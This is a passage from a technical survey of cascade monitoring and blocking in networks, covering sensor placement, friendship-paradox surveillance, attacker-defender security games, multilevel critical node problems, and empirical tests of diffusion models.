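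Under IC, if every node is equally likely to be the source, choosing monitors to detect the largest share of cascades is the same problem as choosing seeds to maximize spread in the graph with every edge reversed. A monitor detects a cascade exactly when a live path leads from the source to it, and reversing the edges turns that into a path from the monitor to the source. If each edge has the same activation probability in both directions, the best seeds are also the best monitors for this objective, though not necessarily for detecting cascades quickly.

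### Water pipes and blogs

Jure Leskovec and five co-authors tested this approach in *Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks* (2007), which introduced the lazy greedy algorithm CELF. One application was placing sensors in drinking-water networks, the largest with about 21,000 junctions. The researchers simulated contamination from many places and at different times of day. In a related design competition, entrants had to propose placements of 5 and 20 sensors. The sensors clustered in densely populated areas when chosen to protect the most people, and were spread more evenly when chosen to detect the most contaminations.

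The other application was choosing which blogs to read to catch stories early. Leskovec and his co-authors collected about 10 million posts from 45,000 blogs over a year and traced the links between posts to see when each story reached each blog. They chose up to 100 blogs, and an upper limit based on the largest remaining gains showed that these achieved about 87% of the best possible reduction, well above the general guarantee. Ranking blogs by simple measures such as number of links did much worse.

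The blog example also shows why the amount of reading matters. When only the number of blogs is limited, the algorithm tends to choose large, popular ones, which publish thousands of posts. Limiting the number of posts instead shifts the choice towards small blogs that pick up stories from elsewhere.

The plain greedy algorithm can also perform badly when monitors have different costs. Suppose the budget is 100, one monitor costs 100 and prevents 100 activations, and 100 others cost 1 each and prevent 99 each, without overlap. Greedy ignores cost and picks the expensive monitor, preventing 100 activations instead of 9,900. Choosing by gain per unit of cost fixes this, but fails if the only alternative to the expensive monitor costs 1 and prevents 2 activations. It then picks the cheaper monitor first, which leaves too little budget for the expensive one. Running both versions and keeping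 the better result guarantees about 32% of the largest possible reduction.

The 87% figure applies to the cascades used to choose the blogs, so even a certified placement can perform poorly on new ones. The small blogs chosen under the limit on posts had caught a few past stories early, partly by luck, and did poorly on later stories. Restricting the choice to blogs that posted regularly helped.

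### Watching people's friends

The methods above require a map of the network or records of many past cascades. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, tried a method that needs neither. They picked people at random, asked them to name friends, and monitored the friends. Health workers can find people to immunize in the same way.

A random person has μ contacts on average, but a random contact has an average of μ + σ²/μ, where σ² is the variance in the number of contacts. In the earlier population, where 1% of people have 100 contacts and everyone else has four, these averages are about 5 and 23. People with more contacts tend to catch an infection sooner.

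Christakis and Fowler followed 744 Harvard undergraduates during the flu season of autumn 2009. They chose 319 at random, and the other 425 had been named as a friend by at least one member of that random group. In diagnoses by the university's health service, the epidemic among the friends ran 13.9 days ahead of the epidemic in the random group, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.9 to 16.6 days. In self-reported symptoms, the lead was only 3.2 days.

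The larger number is based on few cases. Medical staff diagnosed flu in 8% of the students (about 60 people), while 32% reported symptoms that met the researchers' definition of flu. Christakis and Fowler also refitted their model for each day using only the data up to then. With diagnoses, the friends' lead became statistically significant on day 16, 46 days before the estimated peak. With self-reports, it became significant on day 39, supposedly 83 days before the peak. But that peak would fall on day 122, the last day of the study, so the data may have ended before the fitted curve turned down.

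Being named by others identified an early group of students, and each additional nomination was associated with diagnosis 5.7 days earlier. Asking students how popular they were did not identify an early group.

### Where the method worked again and where it didn't

In the largest repetition, *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks* (2014), Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues drew five random groups of 50,000 users from a 2009 Twitter network of 40 million, and for each group an equal number of accounts that its members followed. The followed accounts used the 32 most widespread hashtags an average of 7.1 days earlier than the random groups, and were earlier for all but two of them.

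Part of this lead comes from how often the accounts tweet rather than from contagion. The followed accounts averaged 154 tweets each over six months, compared with 55 in the random groups, so they would tend to use any hashtag first. To correct for this, Garcia-Herranz and colleagues shuffled the tweet times and measured the lead again, this time on 24 hashtags that first appeared during the study. For about 65% of them, the real lead fell outside the range produced by shuffling. Leads ranged from zero to 20 days.

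Other tests suggest that the gain depends on the network. The review *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026) describes a study of tweets during Hurricane Sandy in which friend groups were up to 26 hours ahead of random groups. The lead was longest when the friends were inside the storm zone and the random group was outside it, so some of the lead came from geography.

Shao, Hossain and colleagues (2016), in *Forecasting the Flu*, simulated epidemics on two networks. Monitoring friends gave an average lead of 11 days on a map of internet routing, where the average node had four links and the best-connected had 2,312. It gave no lead on average in a synthetic population of Miami, where the average number of contacts was 50 and the maximum 425. When the number of contacts varies less relative to the average, a friend is closer to an average person.

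Herrera, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks*, found the same in simulations on a network of 4,634 Venezuelan students linked by shared classes. Friends performed almost the same as random students as monitors. But friends gave early warning on a network of 103,425 users of free wireless hotspots in Montreal, where a few users had very many contacts.

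A defender who knows the whole network can usually choose better monitors than friends of randomly chosen people. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* reports simulations on contacts among 3 million Singapore bus passengers, in which watching the best-connected 0.01% gave earlier and more consistent warning than watching friends of a random 1%. The original study, *Efficient detection of contagious outbreaks in massive metropolitan encounter networks* (2014), also found that lead time shrank as the monitors' average centrality fell.

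### What a week of delay costs

If the number of active nodes doubles every D days and A nodes are active when the defender could have noticed, a delay of d days costs

A · (2^(d/D) − 1)

further activations. With 100 active nodes and a doubling time of three days, a one-week delay costs about 400 nodes and a two-week delay about 2,400. Christakis and Fowler put the lag in official US flu surveillance at one to two weeks. If only ten nodes are active at the start of the delay, one week costs about 40. Time spent deciding what to do after the alarm costs just as much as time spent waiting for it. The formula stops working once the cascade begins to run out of inactive nodes.

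Herrera and colleagues derive how much lead a group of monitors gives during this early growth. Let c be the average eigenvector centrality in the network, meaning the average of the values that NetShield uses to score nodes, and let c_M be the average among the monitors. The monitors then reach any given infection rate ahead of the population by

D · log₂(c_M / c)

days. If their average centrality is four times the population's, the lead is two doubling times. That is six days if infections double every three days, but only two days if they double daily. In both cases, when 1% of the monitors are infected, so is 0.25% of the population. A faster epidemic therefore leaves less time to react, although the alarm comes at the same stage.

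In the simulations, the best-connected 1% of Montreal users reached 1% infected 35 days before the population did when each early case infected three others on average. The lead was 18 days when each early case infected five on average.

### False alarms and missed cascades

Shao and colleagues argue that a single infected monitor seldom justifies an expensive response such as closing schools, since the outbreak may die out by itself. They instead look for a set of monitors in which infections peak well before they peak in the whole population. The lead time between the two peaks is not a submodular function of the set, and adding a monitor can even shorten it.

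Waiting for confirmation has a similar effect. Suppose a large outbreak is under way in 1% of weeks, and a monitor raises an alarm in 95% of those weeks and in 5% of the others. Over 10,000 weeks, it gives 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. If the defender acts only when two such monitors agree, and their errors are independent, there are about 90 correct alarms and 25 false ones. But the defender has to wait for the slower monitor. One monitor alone also no longer reduces the penalty, so the reduction is not submodular and the greedy algorithm's guarantee no longer holds.

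Well-connected monitors also make a cascade look bigger than it is. In the Montreal simulations with three infections per early case, the peak among the best-connected users was 29 times the peak in the population. *Limits of Friendship Networks in Predicting Epidemic Risk* (2015) also finds that infection among friends overestimates infection in the population, which helps with early detection but not with judging severity. Monitoring a random group as well gives an estimate of the true level. Christakis and Fowler suggest raising the alarm when the two groups' curves diverge. However, if the difference is tested every day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm grows well above 5%.

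Missed detections are easier to handle in theory. If each monitor works with a known probability, independently of the others, we can treat the set of working monitors as drawn at random before the cascade starts. The reduction is submodular for each draw, so its average over draws is too. The greedy algorithm therefore keeps its guarantee and places backup monitors where they are worth the cost. However, the probabilities are hard to know. A health service that sees only people who seek treatment may miss most cases.

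### An attacker who knows where the monitors are

Suppose two offices share a backup server, and an undetected intruder stays for 30 days. A monitor in an office detects intrusions only in that office, after one day on average. A second monitor in the same office cuts that to half a day. A monitor on the server detects any intrusion, but only on day 28. The defender has two monitors to place.

If 99% of past intrusions started in the first office, the greedy algorithm puts both monitors there. The second monitor cuts the average detection time by 0.99 · 0.5 = 0.495 days, compared with 0.29 days if it were in the other office. An attacker who knows this starts in the second office and goes undetected for the full 30 days. Putting one monitor in each office would raise the average detection time by only 0.2 days, and an intrusion starting in either office would be detected within a day on average.

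To find such placements, Krause, McMahan and colleagues (2008), in *Robust Submodular Observation Selection*, replace the average over cascades with the worst case. If R_i(M) is the reduction in penalty for scenario i, the defender chooses the k monitors that maximize

min over i of R_i(M)

The greedy algorithm fails when used to maximize this minimum. A monitor in one office saves nothing in the worst case, because the attacker can use the other office, while a monitor on the server saves two days. Greedy therefore picks the server first. Adding a monitor in either office then doesn't improve the worst case, so the placement saves two days instead of 29. This gap can be made arbitrarily large, and Krause and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm restricted to k monitors can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best achievable worst-case saving.

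Their algorithm, SATURATE, gets around this by using somewhat more than k monitors. It replaces the minimum with a capped sum, as does Saturate Greedy, which He and Kempe later adapted from it. With a cap of 29 days, a monitor in either office scores 29 and the server scores 2 + 2 = 4, so the algorithm puts one monitor in each office. In general, the monitors it chooses do at least as well in the worst case as the best k monitors, and the number of extra monitors it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of scenarios.

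The attacker may also disable a monitor. In *Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security*, Krause, McMahan and colleagues apply SATURATE to monitors that fail by accident or through manipulation. They treat each possible failure as another scenario, in which the failed monitor contributes nothing. With one monitor in each office, an intruder who can disable either one can again go undetected for 30 days. Adding the server monitor cuts this to 28 days, and putting two monitors in each office cuts it to one day.

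## Planning against an opponent who adapts

If a defender hardens the nodes that past attackers used, the next attacker may start somewhere else. The blocking methods above take the sources as given, so they can't predict how an attacker would respond to the blockers. Predicting this requires a model in which the attacker chooses the sources and the defender chooses the blockers.

### Two hubs and four orders of play

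Suppose hub A has edges to three followers and hub B has edges to two others, and every edge has probability 1. Counting the hub, seeding A activates 4 nodes and seeding B activates 3. The attacker can seed one node, and the defender can harden one node so that it cannot be activated. The outcome depends on who moves first and what the other side can see.

| Order of play | Best play | Nodes activated |
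|---|---|---|
| The defender hardens a node, and the attacker sees which | Harden A; seed B | 3 |
| Both choose at once | Both choose at random between A and B | 12/7, about 1.71, on average |
| The attacker seeds a node, then the defender protects an inactive one | Seed A; protect a follower | 3 |
| The defender hardens a node, the attacker seeds one, and the defender protects another | Harden A; seed B; protect a follower | 2 |

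The first row is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other observes it before acting. *Influence Maximization With Deactivation In Social Networks* (2019) studies an LT version of the third row, in which the defender reacts by deactivating some of the seeds. *Locally Optimal Solutions for Integer Programming Games* (2025) contrasts simultaneous and sequential versions of a similar game.

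### Why randomizing helps

A defender who always hardens A concedes 3 activations, because the attacker seeds B. Always hardening B concedes 4. If the defender instead hardens A with probability p and B otherwise, seeding A activates 4(1 − p) nodes on average and seeding B activates 3p. The attacker will choose the larger, so the defender does best by making them equal, at p = 4/7. Either attack then activates 12/7 nodes on average, fewer than under either fixed defence, because the attacker sometimes seeds the hardened hub.

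When both sides choose at once, the attacker also has to randomize, and seeds B with probability 4/7 even though A is worth more. If the attacker seeded each hub half of the time, the defender would always harden A and concede only 1.5. At 4/7, hardening A and hardening B work equally well, so the defender gains nothing by favoring A.

Knowing the probability of 4/7 doesn't help the attacker, because both attacks have the same expected result. But the defender must keep the actual draw secret. An attacker who sees which hub is open activates 24/7 nodes on average, or about 3.43, which is worse for the defender than a fixed defence of A. The random plan is better than that fixed defence as long as the attacker learns the draw less than 75% of the time. It therefore suits defences that can move, such as inspections or patrols, better than a permanent firewall, which the attacker will eventually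 discover.

Randomizing helps most when a few targets have similar values and the defender can protect a good share of them. If A activated 100 nodes instead of 4, the defender would still concede 3 nodes by always hardening A, and would concede 2.91 on average with the best random plan.

### Adding one plan at a time

On a network of 1,000 nodes, a player who picks 50 of them has more than 10^84 possible plans, so the table of results for every pair of plans is too large to write down or solve. *Security Games for Controlling Contagion* (Tsai, Nguyen and Tambe, 2012) used a double oracle algorithm, which starts with a small table and extends it only when necessary.

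1. Give each side one or more arbitrary plans.
2. Find the best random mix for each side, using only the plans listed so far.
3. Search all possible plans for each side's best response to the other's current mix, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither side has a response that improves on its mix.

Suppose the two-hub network also contains 100 isolated nodes, so each side has 107 choices and the full table has 11,449 entries. The algorithm starts with "harden A" and "seed A". The attacker's best response is to seed B, and once that is in the table, the defender's best response is to harden B. The mix is now 4/7 and 3/7, as before. Seeding any other node activates just one node, which is less than 12/7, so the algorithm stops with a table of four entries.

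Tsai and his co-authors studied a game in which the defender starts a rival cascade under IC instead of hardening nodes. Their example is competing for the support of local leaders in Afghanistan, where the defender can send its teams to different leaders each week. Finding an exact best response in this game is NP-hard, so they also tried faster searches. *Game-Theoretic Target Selection in Contagion-Based Domains* (Tsai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) reports roughly what each combination of searches could solve within 20 minutes on artificial networks with a few large hubs.

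| Defender's search | Attacker's search | Nodes in the network | Seeds per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 15 | 3 |
| Greedy | Exact | 20 | 3 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 100 | 3 |
| Most probable short paths only | Most probable short paths only | 450 | 20 |
| PageRank | PageRank | over 1,000 | 20 |

Only the first two combinations come with a guarantee. With a greedy defender and an exact attacker, Tsai and colleagues prove that the defender gets at least 63% of the optimal payoff. They define the payoff as minus the attacker's spread, but 63% of a negative number is greater than the number itself, so the guarantee can't be right as stated. The proof works if the payoff is the number of activations prevented, counted from the largest spread without any defence. In the two-hub game, that spread is 4 and the optimal plan prevents 2.29 activations. The greedy defender's plan is therefore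 guaranteed to prevent at least 1.44, so the spread could be as high as 2.56.

If the attacker's search is approximate, it may miss the best attack, and the algorithm can stop with a defence that looks stronger than it is. On networks of 8 to 20 nodes, where an exact check was possible, most of the fast combinations were indistinguishable from the optimum. Those that chose the defender's nodes by PageRank did noticeably worse.

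The best mixes contained many plans when edge probabilities were low. A seed then activates few nodes besides itself, so the attacker can easily move to another part of the network. On larger networks with the same number of seeds, the best mixes contained only a few plans.

Other researchers have used the same approach for different kinds of attack. *Power Grid Defense Against Malicious Cascading Failure* (2014) applies it to power grids and finds that the algorithm reaches the optimum even with greedy searches if the attacker can strike only one node. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) replaces the searches with reinforcement learning, training a new attacker or defender against the opponent's current mix of strategies. *MLN-EIGS* (2026) compares approximate responses with an exact method in a game of intercepting a fugitive on a road network.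 Neither of the 2026 papers models IC or LT cascades, so their results may not apply to them.

In all the cascade games above, the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. But an attacker may want data while the defender mainly fears downtime. A defensive plan can then be valuable because it steers the attacker towards a less harmful attack by making the alternatives less attractive. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) scores each candidate plan by its payoff against the attack the defender wants to induce, plus a weighted bonus for how much it discourages each alternative. The algorithm looks for a plan whose score exceeds the value of the current mix.

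### Hardening, attack and quarantine

Even if the attacker can see the defences, the defender can still react after the attack begins. *Multilevel Approaches for the Critical Node Problem* (2021), by Andrea Baggio and three co-authors, combines defence before and after the attack in a three-stage game. The defender hardens some nodes, the attacker sees this and seeds others, and the defender sees the seeds and protects further nodes. Activation then crosses every edge with certainty, except into hardened or protected nodes. Each stage has its own budget, and the defender wants to save as many nodes as possible.

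Planning the stages separately can produce a poor plan. Suppose one 21-node network consists of two fully linked groups of ten and a middle node linked to one member of each group. A second network is a hub with 15 followers. Links run both ways, and each stage has a budget of one.

A defender who ignores the last stage, quarantine, hardens the middle node of the first network, because an attacker could otherwise activate all 21 nodes there. The attacker then seeds the hub of the second network, where quarantine can save only one follower, so 15 nodes become active. Hardening the hub is better, because quarantine works much better in the first network than in the second. The attacker's best reply is then to seed the middle node, and the defender can cut off one of the two groups, which leaves 11 nodes active.

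The three-stage problem is to decide whether there is a hardening plan such that, for every attack, there is a protection plan that saves at least K nodes. Each switch between "there is" and "for every" makes the problem harder. Even checking a proposed hardening plan requires finding the best attack on it, which depends on the best protection. Nabli, Carvalho and Hosteins (2020) prove in *Complexity of the Multilevel Critical Node Problem* that the version with unequal costs and values is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes in which NP is the first level. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2024) proves the same when all nodes have equal costs and values.

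The stages differ in difficulty. On a network with two-way links and equal values, an attacker who faces no later protection only has to seed one node in each of the largest connected components, but choosing whom to protect after the attack is already NP-complete. Nabli and colleagues also warn that a hard stage doesn't necessarily make the whole game hard. For example, a defender who can harden every node doesn't need to solve the attacker's problem.

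In practice, exact solutions exist for networks of about 100 nodes. Nabli and Carvalho (2020), in *Curriculum learning for multilevel budgeted combinatorial problems*, compared the exact solver of Baggio et al. with two shortcuts, using budgets of at most three nodes per stage. One plans the hardening as if there were no last stage. The other is a neural network trained on games with small budgets, then on games with larger ones. The gap is the average difference from the optimal number of saved nodes.

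| Nodes | Exact solver | Separate planning | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 s | 0.3% gap, 6 s | 0.5% gap, 0.4 s |
| 40 | 241 s | 7.6% gap, 13 s | 5.0% gap, 0.9 s |
| 60 | 405 s | 7.3% gap, 38 s | 4.4% gap, 1.5 s |
| 80 | 636 s | 3.8% gap, 60 s | 2.7% gap, 2.8 s |
| 100 | 848 s | 2.7% gap, 207 s | 49.6% gap, 8.7 s |

Nabli and Carvalho describe their results as close to optimal on networks of up to 100 nodes, but the last row doesn't support this. They attribute the jump in the gap to one extreme case out of 85, but the gap is still 17.8% without it. Even the small gaps are hard to interpret, because a hardening plan should be judged against the best possible attack, and they also used the shortcut to choose the attack. If that attack is weak, the hardening looks better than it is.

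*An Expansion-Based Approach for Quantified Integer Programming* (2025) introduces an exact method for problems that alternate between "there is" and "for every", such as this one. Like the double oracle, the method adds one response at a time. In the three-stage game, it would look for a hardening plan that saves at least K nodes against every attack found so far, and then for an attack that defeats the plan. It would add that attack to the list and search again. The search would end when no attack defeats the current plan, or when no plan can save K nodes against every attack on the list, which would prove that saving K nodes is impossible.

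The calculation is even more difficult when hardening sometimes fails. *A Successive Refinement Algorithm for Tri-Level Stochastic Defender-Attacker Problems* (2024) handles this case on grids of 81 nodes, but for the flow of goods through a network rather than for cascades.

*Blocking Adversarial Influence in Social Networks* (2020) drops the last stage and assumes that the attacker picks seeds to cover as many nodes as possible, counting only the seeds and their direct neighbours. Standard optimization software can then solve the defender's problem. In tests on artificial and real networks, the resulting plans limited the spread better than the alternatives. The coverage assumption is least accurate when cascades travel many steps.

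### Protected hubs and self-interested nodes

*Attack, defence, and contagion in networks* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014) models a designer who chooses a network's links and defences, and an adversary who then attacks some nodes and can move on from any node it captures. In a wide range of cases, the best design is a star with all the defence at its centre. Every route between two outer nodes passes through the centre, so defending the centre protects all the outer nodes.

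Several hubs or separate components are sometimes better than a single hub. Suppose a connected group of n nodes is worth n², since every node can reach every other, and the attacker has one strike. A star of 100 nodes whose centre withstands an attack with probability h is worth 10,000h on average after a strike on the centre. If the nodes instead form two undefended groups of 50, one group always survives, worth 2,500. The star is therefore worse if h is below 25%.

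The answer changes in another model by Marcin Dziubiński and Goyal, where a successful attack removes only the node it hits and can't spread. A sparse network with a protected centre is still best if defence is cheap and reliable. If defence is expensive compared with links, the best network is dense, because the extra links provide alternative routes when a node is removed, though they would be dangerous if attacks could spread.

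Often no one controls the whole network, and each machine's owner decides whether to pay for protection. Suppose ten machines are all linked and an attack starts at a random one. If that machine is protected, the attack stops; otherwise it spreads to every unprotected machine. Infection costs an owner 1 and full protection costs 0.45. If m machines are unprotected, each of them becomes infected with probability m/10, so owners stop buying protection once only four are left. Six protected machines give a total expected cost of 4.3, while eight would give 4.0. The seventh owner declines protection because it costs 0.45 and would prevent an expected loss of only 0.4, ignoring the benefit to the other three unprotected owners.

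Now suppose the ten machines have no links, and the attacker picks an unprotected one. Protection costs 0.3. If nobody buys it, each owner faces a 10% risk and the total expected loss is 1. But if everyone has it, no owner wants to give it up, because the only unprotected machine would certainly be attacked. The owners then pay 3 in total to avoid a loss of 1. Every purchase before the last only moves the attack to someone else.

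*Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) finds both effects in a more general model, where each owner chooses the probability of resisting infection. An attacker who chooses where to strike gives owners another reason to overinvest. In the 2013 working paper, Acemoglu and colleagues show that underinvestment isn't automatic. Their conditions for underinvestment include costs that rise steeply enough with the level of protection, and a network that is symmetric or locally resembles a tree. In a model of leaked confidential information, de Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019) find that random attacks always lead to underinvestment, but that underinvestment need not occur when attackers pick the least protected targets.

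Dziubiński and Goyal (2017) show that leaving defence to individual nodes can cause very large losses. Subsidizing protection is a natural remedy when owners protect too little, but it would make things worse among the ten unlinked machines. A regulator therefore needs to know whether attacks are random or targeted, and whether they spread.

### When the attacker isn't the one in the model

The two-hub plan depends on knowing that B activates 3 nodes. If B activates 6 and the attacker knows it, hardening A with probability 4/7 concedes an expected 3.43 nodes. The right plan would harden A 40% of the time and concede 2.4. Always hardening A would concede 6, so randomizing reduces the damage from the error but doesn't eliminate it.

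An attacker may also know the network better than the defender does. *Bayesian security games for controlling contagion* (Tsai, Qian and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which the two sides have different information about the edges. Protection may also be unreliable. In *Defending Elections Against Malicious Spread of Misinformation* (2018), protecting a news channel immunizes each of its readers only with some probability. If hardening a hub works half of the time in the two-hub game, the defender concedes 2.57 with the best random plan, instead of 1.71, and still concedes 3 by always hardening A. Randomizing then reduces the loss by only 0.43, compared with 1.29 when hardening always works.

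The number of targets per attack can vary as well. An attacker who seeds both hubs always gets the one the defender left open, which is worth 3 if the defender hardened A and 4 otherwise. If more than three-quarters of attacks seed both hubs, the defender should harden A every time. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) treats the number of targets per attack as unknown and computes the best plan from how often each number has occurred.

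The random plan has an expected loss of 12/7 whichever hub the attacker seeds, so this figure holds even when attackers don't find their best response. However, the plan can't exploit a predictable attacker. If an attacker has seeded A in 60% of past attacks, always hardening A would reduce the expected loss to 1.2, until the attacker notices and switches to B, which raises the loss to 3.

A more basic assumption is that the attacker chooses only the seeds and leaves the rest to chance, whereas a human intruder can choose which machine to attack next. In *Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games*, Waniek, Michalak and Alshamsi (2018) study an attacker who steers the whole spread, and find that strategies designed for random spread no longer work. Finding the attacker's best route is NP-complete on general networks but easy on stars and trees. Protecting the most central nodes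 is often effective against such an attacker, which they contrast with earlier findings for random spread.

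## How well the models predict spread among people

Most of the cascades in earlier sections came from simulations of IC or LT. To test these models against real people, researchers can compare the size and shape of simulated cascades with recorded ones, check whether a model predicts who activates next, or seed real people and count how many others adopt. A model can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, one that gives everybody the same chance of adopting could match the total number of adopters and still be useless for choosing seeds.

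### Most cascades stop at the seed

Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, traced adoptions in seven online settings. In three, personal links or invitations showed who had brought in whom. In the other four, they credited each adoption to the first of the adopter's contacts who had adopted earlier.

| Setting | Adoptions | Cascades with only a seed | Average size | Adoptions within one step of a seed |
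|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Kindness, a charity campaign | 59,000 | 89% | 1.2 | 99% |
| Zync, for watching videos together | 374,000 | 73% | 1.4 | 96% |
| The Secretary Game | 2,900 | 94% | 1.2 | 97% |
| News stories on Twitter | 288,000 | 95% | 1.2 | 98% |
| Videos on Twitter | 1.3 million | 96% | 1.1 | 96% |
| Friend Sense, a Facebook app | 2,500 | 84% | 1.4 | 94% |
| Yahoo! Voice, paid phone calls | 1.8 million | 92% | 1.2 | 94% |

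Goel and his co-authors found that, in every setting, less than 10% of adoptions belonged to cascades of more than ten people (last column). This is surprising because a few giant cascades can account for nearly all activations even when most cascades are tiny. Bird flu, for example, usually infects a handful of people but has also caused pandemics.

The earlier sample may have been too small to include a large cascade. For *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2016), Goel, Anderson and colleagues therefore followed about a billion postings of news, videos, pictures and petitions on Twitter over a year. The average cascade had 1.3 members, and only one in 4,000 reached 100.

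They measured the shape of these larger cascades by the average distance between two members in the tree of who got the item from whom. If 100 people all copy one account, the average is about 2. If the item passes down a single chain of 101 people, the average is 34. For pictures and videos, the median cascade had an average below 3, even among cascades of 10,000 or more, so a typical large cascade spread mostly from one account with a huge audience. For petitions, which few celebrities post, the median was between 7 and 8.

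Goel, Anderson and their co-authors tested whether IC can produce such cascades by running nearly 100 billion simulations on artificial networks of 25 million people. They used an epidemic model that follows IC's rules with the same probability on every edge. When everyone had a similar number of followers, the cascades were all about the same size, unlike the real ones. When follower counts varied as widely as on Twitter, and a person with the average number of followers activated about 0.5 others on average, the model roughly matched the observed share of large cascades, their average shape and the weak link between size and shape.

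The model failed to produce the variety of shapes among cascades of the same size, even when some items were more contagious than others. Its successful matches are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers tried many settings and reported which ones fit.

For someone choosing seeds, the low transmission rate matters more than the lack of variety. In the physicists' network, with a 10% chance of transmission per joint paper, the first well-chosen seed activated almost a quarter of the nodes. On Twitter, ten ordinary posts led to about three more. A well-chosen seed does better than an ordinary poster, but mainly because more people see the original post.

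This is limited reassurance for a defender, because people in all of these settings chose to adopt and share. Goel, Watts and Goldstein point out that email viruses such as Melissa spread over many generations without anyone's consent, and that surveys that pay respondents to recruit others routinely produce long chains.

### What a second friend adds

Under IC, each active neighbour makes a separate attempt to activate a person, so someone with ten active friends should be far more likely to become active than someone with one. Ver Steeg, Ghosh and Lerman (2011), in *What Stops Social Epidemics?*, tested this on Digg, a news site where users voted for stories and could see how the people they followed had voted. Their data covered 3,553 stories that reached the front page in June 2009, on a network of 279,634 users.

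Users voted for a story 1.3% of the time when one friend had voted for it. From that rate, IC predicts 1 − 0.987², or 2.6%, after two friends have voted and 12.3% after ten. The observed rate barely rose, so IC's prediction for ten friends was about ten times too high. About 63% of the users who saw a story through a friend had more than one friend who voted for it, so the error affects most of these users.

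Ver Steeg and colleagues then simulated a simpler rule, in which a user votes with a fixed probability after the first friend votes and ignores all later votes by friends. Cascades under this rule were about a tenth as large as the epidemic model predicted and closely matched the real ones. *Information is not a Virus, and Other Consequences of Human Cognitive Limits* (2016) also attributes the small outbreaks on Digg to the weak response to repeated exposure.

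The greedy guarantee still holds here even though IC fails. The Digg rule is Kempe and colleagues' example of a rule other than IC and LT that has live-edge graphs, so spread is still submodular, and a planner can still use RR sets after changing how the coins are flipped.

Blocking only some of a user's friends helps a defender less under the Digg rule than under the independent cascade (IC) model. Suppose ten of a user's friends are about to vote for a harmful story. Under IC, blocking nine of them lowers the user's chance of voting from 12.3% to 1.3%. Under the Digg rule, the chance is 1.3% whether one friend votes or all ten do, so the defender has to block all ten to lower it.

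Digg may be a special case. It showed each story once, with a badge giving the number of friends who had voted for it, so a tenth friend's vote did not show the user the story again. Users with ten voting friends also tend to follow many people and may miss more of their activity.

Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, tested reinforcement in a country-scale experiment that randomly exposed people to either one or two friends who had been encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data. They present the results as causal evidence of complex contagion, in which people are more likely to adopt after hearing from several sources. This finding and the one from Digg could both be right, because voting on Digg is free, whereas buying something may take more persuasion.

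A model that predicts the total size of a cascade well may still be wrong about who activates next. Goyal and colleagues' tests on held-out film ratings compared only cascade sizes. In *Activating the "Breakfast Club"*, Hu, Wilder and colleagues (2018) studied individuals in a pilot HIV-awareness campaign among homeless youth and found that information did not spread as the standard models predict. Their alternative model fitted the records better because it let seeds inform people they had no recorded link to and made each seed's influence depend on who the other seeds were.

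### Friends who would have adopted anyway

Friends resemble each other, which can look like influence in a log of their behavior. Suppose half of a population are fans of a band and buy its new album with probability 10%, while everyone else buys it with probability 1%. Nobody influences anybody, but 90% of each person's friends are in the same group as that person. Someone with a friend who bought the album then buys it 8.4% of the time, compared with 5.3% for someone whose friend did not. A planner who fits IC to these purchases will find influence between friends where there is none.

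News from outside the network has the same effect. If a television programme mentions a video, many friends will post it within hours of each other, and the log will seem to show a cascade. Two of the four largest cascades that Goel, Watts and Goldstein found were separate introductions of the same new Justin Bieber video, which was widely publicized at the time.

Missing edges bias the results the other way. If someone adopts an app because a colleague recommended it over lunch, the data will show a new seed instead of another step in the cascade. *Social Contagion* (2012) warns that missing information can change the apparent structure of a cascade. Goel, Watts and Goldstein suspect that unseen channels account for few adoptions of the online products they studied. The 2016 study supports their view, since it found similar patterns for hashtags that were unlikely to spread outside Twitter.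 There is no comparable evidence for the homeless youth, whose conversations are not logged.

Lee and colleagues randomized who got encouragement. This removes the bias from similarity and outside news, because on average these affect both groups equally, but it does not fill in the missing edges.

### Different seeds for much the same spread

Aral and Dhillon (2018) set edge probabilities based on the sender's influence and the receiver's susceptibility, rather than by a simple rule. They varied whether influential people clustered together or kept apart, whether susceptible people did, and whether influential people were themselves easy to influence. They took these patterns from earlier experiments and did not measure them in the twelve networks they used (six real and six artificial). All of their cascades were simulated.

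They chose up to 100 seeds under the richer model and under simpler ones, then compared the spread when the richer model was true.

| Simpler assumption | Average loss of spread | Seeds in common with the richer model |
|---|---|---|
| IC, 10% on every edge | 12.5% | 15.4% |
| IC, influence and susceptibility at random | 17.2% | 11% |
| LT, weights of 1 divided by incoming edges | 23.1% | 32% |
| LT, influence and susceptibility at random | 34.0% | 21% |

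Averaged over the four rows, the loss of spread is 21.7% and the seed overlap is 19.8%. Seed overlap is a poor guide to how much spread is lost, though Aral and Dhillon stress how different the seeds are. With a probability of 10% on every edge, a planner using IC picked about 85% of the seeds "wrongly" and lost an eighth of the spread. The planner using LT got twice as many seeds right but lost almost twice as much spread.

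The best seeds under the richer model had fewer links than the seeds from the constant-probability model, and their contacts knew one another better. Aral and Dhillon suggest looking for such people, but this isn't enough. In their own results, the seeds chosen with random influence and susceptibility had similar numbers of links and similarly close-knit contacts, and still lost more spread. A planner would have to measure who influences whom.

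### Seeding real villages

Field trials measure spread among real people, so they don't depend on a simulation being realistic. However, most test a simple way of choosing people rather than IC or LT.

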